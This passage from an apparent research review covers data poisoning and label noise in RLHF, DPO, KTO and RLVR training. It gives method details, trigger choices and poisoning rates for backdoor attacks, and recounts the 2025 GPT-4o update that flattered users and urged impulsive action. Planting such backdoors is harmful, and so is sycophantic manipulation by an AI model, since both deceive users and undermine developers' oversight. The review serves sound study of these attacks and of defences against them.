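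*SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) proved that earlier attacks of this kind fail in some environments, because agents also take later rewards into account. Suppose the attacker gives a reward of 1 for its chosen action, which leads to a state worth 5, and −1 for another action, which leads to a state worth 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the chosen action is worth $1+4.5=5.5$ and the other is worth $-1+9=8$, so the agent takes the other action. *SleeperNets* instead adjusts each false reward to offset the agent's expected later rewards. An annotator who compares whole responses doesn't face this problem, because the episode ends with the response.

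The attacker in these experiments has more power than an annotator, because they alter both what the agent sees and the exact reward it gets. Atari agents also train on tens of millions of frames, so poisoning 0.025% of them still means poisoning thousands. Preference datasets are much smaller, so thousands of poisoned comparisons can be several percent of the data.

### A secret word in human feedback

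Rando and Tramèr ran the first full test of a universal backdoor in RLHF. They used about 42,500 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to make chatbots less harmful. They added the secret word to the prompt and swapped the labels in a random share of these comparisons. They then trained reward models based on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, and measured how often each model scored the safer answer higher when the prompt contained the secret word.

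| Share of comparisons poisoned | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

The 0.5% row represents only 212 comparisons. When the secret word was absent, the poisoned reward models were as accurate as clean ones, so an ordinary evaluation would not have revealed the attack.

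These figures should be read against a range of 27% to 73%, rather than 0% to 100%. The smaller clean model agrees with the human labels 73% of the time, so a model that reversed all its judgements would agree 27% of the time. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, the reward model prefers harmful answers only slightly more often than not, but with 5% poisoned it reverses nearly all of the clean model's judgements.

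When Rando and Tramèr used the smaller reward models to train chatbots, the backdoor appeared only once about 5% of the comparisons, or some 2,100, were poisoned, and it became stronger at 10%. The threshold was the same for chatbots of both sizes. A higher poisoning rate makes the reward model more confident in its reversed judgements. It also puts more prompts with the secret word into the reinforcement learning stage, so the chatbot has more chances to produce a harmful answer and be rewarded for it.

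The amount of poison needed also depended on the number of training passes and the topics targeted. With 3% poison, a second pass through the reinforcement learning data was enough to plant a backdoor, though a weaker one than a single pass at 5% produced. Two passes at 3% expose the model to more poisoned prompts than one pass at 5%, so Rando and Tramèr infer that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees. An attacker who poisoned only prompts about murder also succeeded at 3%, but that backdoor worked poorly on other topics.

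Reinforcement learning made the backdoor harder to plant but more general. When Rando and Tramèr used only supervised fine-tuning on data that was 5% or 10% poisoned, the secret word did not unlock harmful answers on new prompts and topics, but it did after reinforcement learning.

The researchers consider poisoning 5% of the data probably impractical for a real attacker. But they simulated the attack on an existing dataset, in which other models had written the answers. A real annotator could tailor prompts to the model under attack and might need less poisoned data. However, the simulation also favours the attacker in some ways, because it assumes that the same annotator writes the prompt and ranks the answers, and that nobody checks the labels.

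Rando and Tramèr also measured harm indirectly, using a clean reward model's average score for answers to 224 prompts. By that measure, the poisoned chatbots stayed safe when the secret word was absent. In their published sample conversations, however, chatbots with 10% poison replied with only an ellipsis when a harmful request lacked the secret word. Such answers are harmless, but a developer who read a few would notice that something had gone wrong.

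### Choosing which labels to flip

Rando and Tramèr mostly poisoned randomly chosen comparisons. An attacker who can inspect the data may do more damage by flipping the same number of labels.

*RLHFPoison* tests this with a subtler goal, making a chatbot's answers longer, which would raise the cost of running it. The attack starts with comparisons in which the rejected answer is longer, drops those where a flip would most impair the model's ability to recognize harm, and flips the remaining ones with the greatest difference in length. The target was a 7-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF on a dataset of about 330,000 comparisons, 5% of them flipped.

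The clean model's answers averaged 63 tokens. Flipping randomly chosen comparisons in which the rejected answer was longer raised the average to 74, and the full selection method raised it to 86. The model trained with selected flips gave a longer answer than the clean model to 73% of prompts, compared with 57% for the model trained with random flips. As a side effect, the share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 13.7% with random flips and to 9.9% with selected ones. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the selection method lost its advantage over random flips.

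When the attack covered only questions beginning with "How", the chatbot gave longer answers to 70% of those questions, but also to 54% of other prompts. A common word is therefore a poor way to limit the attack to chosen prompts. The method also assumes that the attacker can see the entire dataset before choosing which preference labels to flip, which an individual annotator normally cannot.

Choosing which comparisons to flip made a larger difference under DPO. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used the same Anthropic dataset and kind of backdoor as Rando and Tramèr. The attacker trains a clean model with DPO, then finds the comparisons in which that model most strongly favours the better answer and flips those. The table gives GPT-4's harmfulness ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, for the answers of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model when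 the trigger was present, after five passes through the data.

| Share of comparisons poisoned | Chosen at random | Chosen with the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

When the attacker chose which comparisons to poison at random, DPO needed about as much poison as RLHF, for which Rando and Tramèr needed about 5%. Poisoning 0.5% or 1% of DPO's data at random had no visible effect, but with careful selection, 0.5% did as much harm as 4% chosen at random. Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that DPO is much easier to poison than RLHF, but the results for random selection don't support that. The two methods differ in how much selection helps the attacker. Rando and Tramèr also tried flipping the comparisons whose answers differed most in harmfulness, and it made little difference to their reward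 models. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that RLHF's two stages protect it from efficient attacks.

The 0.5% result also required longer training and varied between models. After two passes through the data, the attacked Llama 2 model scored 2.09, hardly more than the 1.99 for random flips. On Mistral 7B, poisoning 0.5% of the data had only about a quarter of the effect of poisoning 4% after five passes, as measured by a clean reward model.

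It isn't obvious why selection works so well. A flipped label changes the model more when the model favours the other answer, but never more than twice as much as at the start of training. That seems too small to explain why selection reduced the amount of poisoned data needed about eightfold. The two answers in each selected pair probably also differ more clearly in harmfulness, so the model learns more from each pair about what the attacker wants.

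The attacker would have to know which model the developer plans to train. The most influential 0.5% of comparisons for Mistral and for Google's Gemma had 22% in common, but those for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with either.

Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried making the model harmful on all prompts, without a trigger. This required poisoning about 25% of the comparisons when they were carefully selected, which had the same effect as poisoning 50% at random. The theory predicts that an attack without a trigger needs more poisoned data than one with a trigger, because every false label competes with honest labels on similar prompts. A weaker KL penalty made the models easier to poison, which also agrees with the theory.

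### Planting a name or an opinion

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model mention a company, product or political group in a positive or negative light, rather than give harmful answers. They added comparisons in which the preferred answer contained the desired mention. They added 3,500 to a dataset of 349,000 comparisons from Reddit (1%) and 2,000 to a dataset of 44,000 from Anthropic (4.6%).

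The victim, a model with 11 billion parameters, was trained by repeated best-of-$n$ sampling, each time on the best-scoring of 32 answers to each prompt. After three rounds, the attack had succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of target, sentiment and dataset. Baumgärtner and colleagues counted a success if the desired mentions became more common and appeared in at least 10% of answers. In 10 of the 12 positive cases, at least 95% of answers contained a positive mention, whatever the prompt was about. Negative mentions were much harder to plant, and in five cases they appeared in 3% of answers or fewer.

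Best-of-$n$ sampling can amplify a rare behaviour very quickly. If 5.3% of a model's answers mention the target, at least one of 32 answers will do so with probability

$$1-(1-0.053)^{32}\approx 0.82$$

and a thoroughly poisoned reward model will pick it. If only 0.1% of answers mention the target, the probability is 3%. This fits the experiment, in which the attack succeeded every time the model already produced the desired mention in more than 5.3% of its answers before the first round. The attacker had a head start here, because the poisoned answers were also in the supervised fine-tuning data. Rando and Tramèr gave their attacker the same head start, but they report that their attack also works when the fine-tuning data are clean.

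*POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, nearly all of them trained with DPO. In one of its two attacks, 3% of the comparisons end with a trigger, the question "What do you think?", and favour an answer that names one of four targets (Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration). Success is the increase in the share of answers that name the target when the trigger is present. Averaged over the four targets, this increase ranged from 0.7 to 82 percentage points across models.

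Much of this variation may come from the trigger. With 3% of the data poisoned, Llama 3 8B named Tesla in about 6% more of its answers when the question was the trigger, but the increase was 97 percentage points when the trigger was Rando and Tramèr's secret word. Triggers that did not fit the surrounding text generally worked better, and the ordinary word "please" worked badly on both models tested.

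Triggers that were not in the poisoned data also activated the backdoors. In another experiment, the trigger was a line giving the current year. The poisoned comparisons mentioned 2024 or 2025, and the clean ones mentioned 2022 or 2023. Llama 3 8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for the clean years and 27 for the poisoned ones. It was 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027, although neither year appeared in training. The model had learned something like "from 2024 onwards" instead of two particular strings.

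### How the effect grows with the dose

Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate $r$ from 0.01% to 5% for three models. They found that the logarithm of the target's frequency $f$ grows roughly in a straight line with $r$. For Llama 3 8B and Tesla, the fitted line is

$$\log f = 143.37\,r-7.41$$

Each extra percentage point of poison therefore multiplies the frequency by about 4.2. The formula suggests that very small doses have little effect, although Fu and colleagues take it as a sign that even minimal poison can greatly change a model's behaviour. It gives a frequency of 0.06% with no poison, 0.07% with 0.1% poison, 4.5% with 3% and 79% with 5%. Experiments that follow this formula can therefore appear to show a safe threshold if they test only low poisoning rates, or a collapse if they test high ones.

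The relationship must also stop holding at some point, because a frequency can't exceed 100%. The fitted line for the same model and Trump passes that limit at a poisoning rate of 2.7%, well inside the range that Fu and colleagues tested. The formula is useful for describing how the effect begins to grow, but it can't predict how much poison another model would need.

### Learning a preference without acting on it

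In a test from October 2026, an attacker who controlled a tenth of the preference comparisons achieved little. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, mainly studied supervised fine-tuning. They built poisoned datasets that also improve a model's benchmark scores, which gives developers a reason to use them. When 2% to 10% of the data was poisoned, the planted behaviour appeared in 82% to 100% of test cases.

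They then tried DPO with 10% of the preference data poisoned. The trigger was any prompt about AI, and the goal was to make the model express a negative attitude toward AI without being asked. After training, Pythia-2.8B did this on 30% of new prompts and Qwen2.5-7B on 7%, up from 1% for each before training.

The models learned the poisoned preferences. Pythia gave the attacker's preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 98.7% of the poisoned pairs, and Qwen in 99.6%. But DPO rewards only the gap between the two answers' probabilities. If training makes the rejected answer a thousand times less likely and leaves the preferred one as rare as before, the model ranks the preferred answer far above the rejected one but is no more likely to write it. Wu and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation.

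The result doesn't mean DPO is safe, since DPO also produced the 97-point increase in mentions of Tesla. A general topic is a vaguer trigger than a secret word, and an attitude is harder for a model to learn than a name. Wu and colleagues trained for a single pass and ran each configuration once, so the difference between 30% and 7% might change with another run.

### Why the poisoning rates differ

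The published rates run from 0.5% to 10%, but they answer different questions.

| Experiment | What counts as success | Training | Poison | Result | What helped or hindered the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Harmful answers to any request that contains a secret word | RLHF, one pass | 5% | Backdoor appears | The backdoor has to work on every harmful topic |
| *RLHFPoison* | A longer answer than the clean model's | RLHF | 5% | 73% of prompts | Small changes count, and the attacker sees all the data |
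| Baumgärtner and colleagues | A favourable or unfavourable mention in at least 10% of answers | Best-of-32, three rounds | 1% or 4.6% | 18 of 24 cases | Picking the best of 32 answers amplifies rare mentions |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | A higher harm rating from GPT-4 when a trigger is present | DPO, up to five passes | 0.5% | Rating of 3.4 out of 5 | The attacker sees all the data and trains a clean model first |
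| Fu and colleagues | More answers that name a target | DPO | 3% | 0.7 to 82 percentage points | An ordinary phrase is a weak trigger |
| Wu and colleagues | A negative attitude on a whole topic | DPO, one pass | 10% | 30% and 7% of prompts | The trigger is broad and the behaviour is subtle |

The results depend heavily on how success is measured. The 73% in *RLHFPoison* counts any answer that is even one token longer than the clean model's, so a model no more long-winded than the clean one would score about 50%. Making a model name Tesla is also a much smaller change than making it comply with any harmful request. If Fu and colleagues had required the target to appear in 95% of answers, many of their attacks would have failed at 3% poisoning.

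In these experiments, the choice between DPO and similar methods mattered less than the trigger, the target and the attacker's access to the data. When Fu and colleagues used five such algorithms to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on poisoned data, the average damage varied only from 23 to 30 points.

The results only partly support the view that small amounts of false feedback hardly matter. Random flips did little harm at low rates, and the backdoor was weaker in the chatbot after RLHF than in the reward model. But 212 false comparisons from a well-informed attacker clearly affected a DPO-trained model.

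### One user with a few hundred votes

All these attackers can edit a training dataset in some way, but an ordinary chatbot user can only write prompts and vote on the answers. Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that this can be enough to teach a model false facts. They trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single votes instead of comparisons. KTO makes upvoted answers more likely and downvoted ones less likely, relative to a reference model.

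The attacker needs the model to produce the false statement before they can vote for it. They therefore ask the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and upvote the false one when it appears. The random choice has a purpose. If the model picks the false statement with probability $p$, the attacker can upvote it in a share $p$ of attempts. Each upvote strengthens the preference for it roughly in proportion to $1-p$, because an answer that is already certain can't become more likely. The average effect of an attempt is proportional to

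$$p(1-p)$$

which is largest when $p$ is one half. At $p=0.01$ or $p=0.99$, the effect is about 25 times smaller.

Hilel and colleagues invented an animal called a wag and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 examples, 10% of them from the attacker. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to a false answer and a healthy one for each question about wags. The false answer was more probable in 5% of cases before the attack and 51% afterwards. The figure rose to 65% when the attacker included the question itself in the prompts, and to 97% when the attacker could write training examples directly.

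The attack also worked with false financial news. The model favoured the false headline in 34% of cases without malicious votes, and in 75% to 87% with 250 to 1,000 of them. The attack made the model prefer insecure code in 53% of cases, up from 3% or less, but this took 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000.

These percentages come from a forced choice between two statements, so they don't show how often the model would repeat the false claim when asked an open question about the stock market. The ordinary feedback also did little to counteract the attacker's votes, because it covered unrelated topics and came from a dataset the model had already trained on. The experiments cover one model and one training method. Hilel and colleagues add that commercial developers may already filter out such votes.

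Still, the result weakens the common argument that user feedback is safe because users can only reinforce what the model already generates. A user can get a model to generate almost any sentence by asking it to repeat that sentence. In these experiments, votes on those repetitions affected what the model treated as true even when it wasn't asked to repeat anything.

### Backdoors without any false rewards

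When a program checks a model's answers to mathematics or coding problems, no annotator supplies the reward, so it might seem that nobody can falsify it. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, planted a backdoor in this kind of training without touching the program that checks the answers. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

The attacker adds prompts that combine a checkable problem with a harmful request. The model tends to earn the reward only if it also complies with the request, because a refusal ends the attempt. The checker correctly rewards each right answer, but the right answers occur together with the harmful behaviour, so reinforcement learning strengthens both.

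The attack used 200 poisoned prompts, about 2% of the training data. Guo and colleagues tested it on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and three kinds of task. When the trigger was present, the models gave harmful answers in 60% to 76% of cases, compared with 9% to 25% before training. Training on only clean problems barely changed the original rates. The poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on ordinary tasks and were about as safe when the trigger was absent.

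This attack resembles the ones on game-playing agents more closely than poisoned comparisons do. The model receives a numerical reward for its own behaviour, as an Atari agent does, and finds the harmful behaviour by trial and error. Unlike the *TrojDRL* attacker, who rewrites the rewards, this attacker changes only the situations in which the model earns them. The poisoning rate was still about 80 times the 0.025% reported for Atari agents, but the number of poisoned examples was much lower.

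### Whether the share or the number matters

A developer who collects ten times as many honest comparisons cuts the poisoning rate to about a tenth. This protects the model only if an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned data rather than the number of poisoned examples. The strongest evidence that the share may not matter comes from pretraining. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents in which a trigger phrase precedes gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They found a similar pattern in supervised fine-tuning but did not test preference data.

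Three of the feedback experiments give partial evidence. Baumgärtner and colleagues added 2,000 comparisons to one dataset and 3,500 to another. Both attacks mostly succeeded, although the share of added comparisons was more than four times as high in the first dataset as in the second. The datasets also differed in other ways, so this isn't a controlled test.

Hilel and colleagues kept the number of malicious votes at 1,000 and increased the ordinary feedback from 2,000 examples to 10,000. This cut the malicious share of the feedback from 33% to 9%, but the model still favoured the false news in 73% of cases, down from 85%.

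Guo and colleagues compared training on the 200 poisoned prompts alone with training on the same prompts mixed into 8,000 to 13,000 clean problems. The backdoor was stronger with the mixture in 14 of 15 comparisons. The differences were usually only one or two percentage points, but adding clean data did not weaken the attack.

Clean data may even be necessary for some backdoors. Clarke and colleagues (2026) found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that, in small models, poisoned data with little effect alone can create a hidden backdoor once someone adds clean, contrasting data. A likely reason is that a model needs examples of normal behaviour without the trigger, which honest annotators supply, to learn that its behaviour should depend on the trigger.

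These results agree with the theory for fixed datasets, in which only honest comparisons that contradict the false ones weaken the attack. Rando and Tramèr found that 3% poison over two passes was weaker than 5% over one, which seems to suggest that the share of poisoned comparisons matters more than their number, but the second pass only repeats the same poisoned prompts, so this isn't a fair test of number. A better test would keep 2,000 triggered comparisons fixed while increasing the honest ones from 40,000 to several hundred thousand, and would track the backdoor through all of RLHF.

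### Larger models and poison

Larger models are not reliably harder to poison. Rando and Tramèr found the same 5% threshold at 7 and 13 billion parameters. In experiments by Fu and colleagues, the effect of size varied by model family. In the Yi 1.5 family, the planted names became rarer as model size increased. In the Qwen 2.5 family, poisoning raised the frequency of the names by 8 percentage points in the smallest model, 78 at 14 billion parameters, and 54 at 32 billion. In Llama 2, the increase was 67 points at 7 billion parameters but only 12 at 13 billion.

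Fu and colleagues' second attack poisoned 5% of the data to make models less helpful, truthful, honest or obedient to instructions when the trigger was present. Among the Qwen 2.5 models, the average damage grew with each increase in size, from 16 points to 33. A larger model may learn more from its training data, including the part the attacker wrote. Experiments with automatically checked rewards showed a weak trend in the other direction. On mathematics, the backdoor worked in 74% of cases for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 64% for the 14-billion-parameter one.

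All the results on poisoned feedback come from fairly small models. Fu and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters, Guo and colleagues up to 14 billion, and Rando and Tramèr up to 13 billion. Baumgärtner and colleagues used a model with 11 billion, and the results reported here from *RLHFPoison* and from Pathmanathan, Hilel, Wu and their respective colleagues come from models with about 7 billion or fewer. Commercial chatbots are much larger, and their developers train them in more stages and on data that outsiders can't inspect. Trends also change direction from one model family to the next, so there is no sound way to extrapolate a poisoning rate from these experiments to a commercial system.

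## Whether honest mistakes do the same damage as malice

The attackers in the poisoning experiments corrupted between 0.5% and 10% of the training feedback in most cases. Honest annotators make far more mistakes than that. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, estimate that 20% to 40% of the comparisons in common use are incorrect, yet models trained on them still improve. Whether a few hundred malicious labels have little effect among so many mistakes depends on where the mistakes fall.

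Random error is equally likely on every pair of answers, such as when an annotator clicks the wrong button. Systematic error occurs mostly on certain kinds of pairs, such as when annotators favour long answers or answers that agree with them. In a deliberate attack, someone chooses which pairs to mislabel.

### What random flips do to the signal

Suppose that a share $p$ of honest annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and that every label then flips with the same probability $e$. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, use this model of noise. The share of labels that favour A becomes

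$$\tilde p=(1-e)\,p+e\,(1-p)\quad\Rightarrow\quad \tilde p-\tfrac12=(1-2e)\bigl(p-\tfrac12\bigr)$$

The preference signal is how far the labels are from an even split. Flipping each label at random with probability $e$ multiplies this signal by $1-2e$, which weakens it but doesn't reverse it unless $e$ exceeds one half. If 80% of annotators prefer A and 30% of labels flip, 62% of the labels still favour A.

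| Labels flipped at random | Signal left | Apparent lead of an answer that is really 2 points better | Comparisons needed, relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 2.00 | 1 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.42 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 60% | 0.99 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 40% | 0.63 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 20% | 0.31 | 25 |
| 45% | 10% | 0.15 | 100 |

The last column is for pairs on which people are almost evenly divided. Noise shrinks the signal but not the chance variation in a sample, so the number of comparisons needed to find the true favourite grows with the noise rate $e$ as $1/(1-2e)^2$. Going from no noise to 10% multiplies that number by about 1.6, whereas going from 40% to 45% quadruples it.

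A smaller reward lead has the same effect on the trained model as a stronger KL penalty, because the exact solution of the RLHF objective depends only on the reward divided by $\beta$. Random noise therefore tends to leave a model close to where it started, and it doesn't push the model toward any particular bad behaviour.

But random flips preserve the direction only on average. Suppose ten comparisons bear on some rare feature, and honest annotators would agree on all ten. With 30% random flips, the wrong answer wins a majority about 5% of the time, and with 45%, it wins 26% of the time. A reward model learns about many rare features, so it will probably get some backwards by chance.

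### Why chosen flips escape this result

The calculation assumes that every pair's label is equally likely to be flipped. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 comparisons, 60 of them about medicines, and 50 of its labels are flipped. If the flips are random, about 5% of the labels on each topic are wrong and each topic keeps about 90% of its signal. If an attacker puts all 50 flips on the medicine questions, $e$ is 0.83 there and the factor $1-2e$ is −0.67. The reward model then learns the opposite of honest annotators' preferences about medicines, although 95% of the dataset's labels are still correct. A backdoor is the extreme case, because $e$ is 1 on every prompt that contains the trigger.

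Systematic error can reverse the signal in the same way without an attacker. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tested an ordinary reward model on pairs of answers in which the worse one was deliberately longer and better formatted. The model picked the better answer 33.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 76.4% on the easy pairs in the same benchmark.

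### Imperfect teachers in robot control

Researchers who train robots from human comparisons studied mistaken labels before most language model researchers did. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built the *B-Pref* benchmark around simulated teachers because collecting human judgements for every experiment would take too long. Each teacher compares two short clips of a robot's behaviour using a reward function hidden from the learning algorithm.

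One teacher is always right, and another gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. A third chooses according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it errs mostly when the two clips are close in quality. The others skip pairs in which neither clip shows the desired behaviour, declare ties when the clips are about equally good, or give more weight to the end of a clip.

Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on two walking tasks and two tasks with a robot arm. Both algorithms did fairly well when the labels were correct, but often did badly with the two teachers that gave wrong labels. Skipping comparisons and declaring ties did no such harm, so missing judgements evidently do less damage than wrong ones. On the four-legged robot, teachers that skipped or declared ties even worked better than a perfect teacher that always picked a winner.

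*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested PEBBLE, the better of those two algorithms, at higher error rates. With 10% of labels flipped at random, a robot arm trained with PEBBLE pressed a button successfully 93.1% of the time. With 30% flipped, its success rate was 22.0%, even though it received twice as many comparisons. By the calculation above, it would have needed about four times as many as in the 10% case to make up for the weaker signal.

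Extra feedback helped in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. At 30% noise, a robot trained with their algorithm, which filters out suspicious labels, succeeded 38.8% of the time with 10,000 comparisons and 80.0% with 20,000. At 20% noise, doubling the feedback made almost no difference because the robot already succeeded 92.2% of the time.

Their experiments also include a mild systematic error, in which the teacher gives too much weight to the end of each clip. This reduced PEBBLE's score on one walking task from 877 to 763, but hardly affected its scores on the four-legged robot or button tasks. The end of a clip is presumably a good guide to the rest, so this bias rarely changes which clip the teacher prefers.

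Real people can be much less accurate than the simulated teachers. Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to compare clips of a one-legged robot learning to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their choices disagreed with an expert-written reward function. With the filter, the robot still learned to do consecutive backflips from 100 of these comparisons. Automated teachers are not necessarily more accurate, since *TREND* (2025) reports error rates of up to 40% when vision-language models judge robot behaviour.

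### Errors that depend on the example

If the students' errors had been random, only a fifth of the signal would have been left. But people probably make more mistakes when two clips look alike, and those mistakes may matter less. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much the pattern of errors matters. They trained three simulated robots using Cheng and colleagues' filter, and compared random flips with the same number concentrated on particular pairs.

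The concentrated flips did more damage than random ones in 20 of 24 combinations of robot and error pattern at a 10% error rate, and in 16 of 24 at 40%. Scores varied widely between runs, so many of the individual differences could be chance, but some were very large. With 40% of labels wrong, the HalfCheetah robot scored 309 when the errors were random and 2 when they fell on the pairs the reward model was least sure about.

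Other patterns of error did less damage than random noise. The Walker robot scored 120 with 40% random errors but 360 when the errors fell mostly on similar clips. Confusing two nearly identical clips gives the reward model little false information. Errors on pairs where the model's prediction is uncertain can mislead it more, because the clips may differ greatly in quality and the model may not have learned this yet.

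Li and colleagues also built an adversary that knows the right answers and flips the labels most likely to get past the filter. At a 30% error rate, it reduced the four-legged robot's score to 85, compared with 313 for random errors. But the Walker scored higher with the adversary (550) than with random errors (363). The adversary chose flips that were hard to detect, and those need not be the most harmful.

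In another test, a small vision-language model compared images of a pole balancing on a cart. It was wrong 45.8% of the time, yet the agent scored −201 with the model's answers and −2,237 with random errors at the same rate. Most of the model's errors were on similar images. Two larger versions made fewer errors, but random errors did less harm than theirs. Li and colleagues ran each larger version only once, so this reversal may be due to chance. Even so, the error rate alone doesn't predict the damage well.

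### Random noise in language model training

Gao, Alon and Metzler made similar measurements for language models. They used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts and to hold helpful conversations. They treated the judgments of a much larger reward model as correct, so they could control exactly how many labels were wrong. They then measured how often the reward model preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's.

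Ten more points of noise lowered this win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The trained model still won more than half the time at 45% noise, and training made the model worse only at 50%, where the labels carry no information. The shrinking signal roughly predicts this pattern. Strengthening the KL penalty didn't help and sometimes hurt, which makes sense if noise already acts like a stronger penalty.

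Gao, Alon and Metzler compared three sources of error: uniform random flips, Bradley-Terry choices, and a judge whose scores contain random error. All three did about the same harm at the same error rate, and they conclude that the harm depends on the rate of error rather than its type. But none of the three favours a particular kind of bad answer, so the conclusion doesn't extend to systematic error or attacks. The robot experiments also contradict it for errors that depend on the example.

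Reward models seem even more tolerant. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) randomly flipped labels in four public datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They found little effect until 30% to 40% of the labels were wrong. With 30% flipped, the models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy.

These percentages overstate how well the reward models hold up, because a model that guesses is right half the time. If a reward model's best accuracy is 70%, keeping 95% of it gives an accuracy of 66.5%, but keeping 79% gives 55%, which is a quarter of its original advantage over guessing. The worst result came from a 7-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's data, and most of the others were above 90%.

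Shen and colleagues also found that as they flipped more labels, the probability that a reward model gave to the better answer moved toward one half, though the model's preferences mostly didn't reverse. Accuracy counts only which answer scores higher, so it doesn't measure this loss of confidence. On one dataset, the reward model trained on clean labels was overconfident, and flipping 30% of the labels made the probabilities more realistic, reducing the average calibration error from 0.183 to 0.086.

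Both the robots and the language models get worse slowly at first, then faster as the error rate approaches one half. The robots appear more fragile, but they learn their task from scratch, often from a few thousand comparisons or fewer, while a language model can already write competent answers before it sees any comparisons. The studies also measure success differently, so they don't show whether one kind of system tolerates noise better.

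### How noisy public datasets are

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a tool that flags suspicious labels to estimate the noise in five public datasets.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language models | 6.1% |
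| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | People | 47.8% |

Random flips can't fully explain the highest figures. If 39% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset were randomly flipped, even a perfect reward model would agree with only 61% of them, but Rando and Tramèr's clean model agreed with 73% on the harmlessness part of the dataset. Pan and colleagues appear to have judged each answer separately, since their count for this dataset is about twice the number of pairs. A good answer that lost to a better one could then look mislabelled.

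The low figures may be too low, because a tool that looks for inconsistent labels will tend to miss a consistent bias. If a language model always favours confident answers, for example, its labels will look clean. Pan and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their training method, which assumes that correct labels are more consistent than wrong ones. An attacker could break that assumption by making false labels follow a regular pattern.

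### Flattery without an attacker

The best-known case of systematic error in a deployed chatbot arose without false labels. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed. In its first statement,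 *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good. A small group of users seemed to like the model, while some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the model. The user trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the training, so it was likely to miss the same problem. Adding more users would have averaged out random errors in the ratings, but not a shared preference for answers that agree with the user.

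A small bias can cause a large change in behaviour. Suppose two answers are equally good except that one agrees with the user, and 55% of raters prefer the one that agrees. The reward model learns to score that answer 0.2 points higher. If the starting model agrees with the user half the time and $\beta$ is 0.1, ideal training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, and the trained model agrees 88% of the time.

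More data would not help, because the reward model has learned the raters' preference correctly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) assumes unlimited data and exact optimization, and finds that the flattery comes from the preferences themselves. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), earlier research on existing comparisons found that people tend to prefer answers that match a user's views. The paper examines another source of systematic error, shifts in the rater's own state.

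### Learning which users to manipulate

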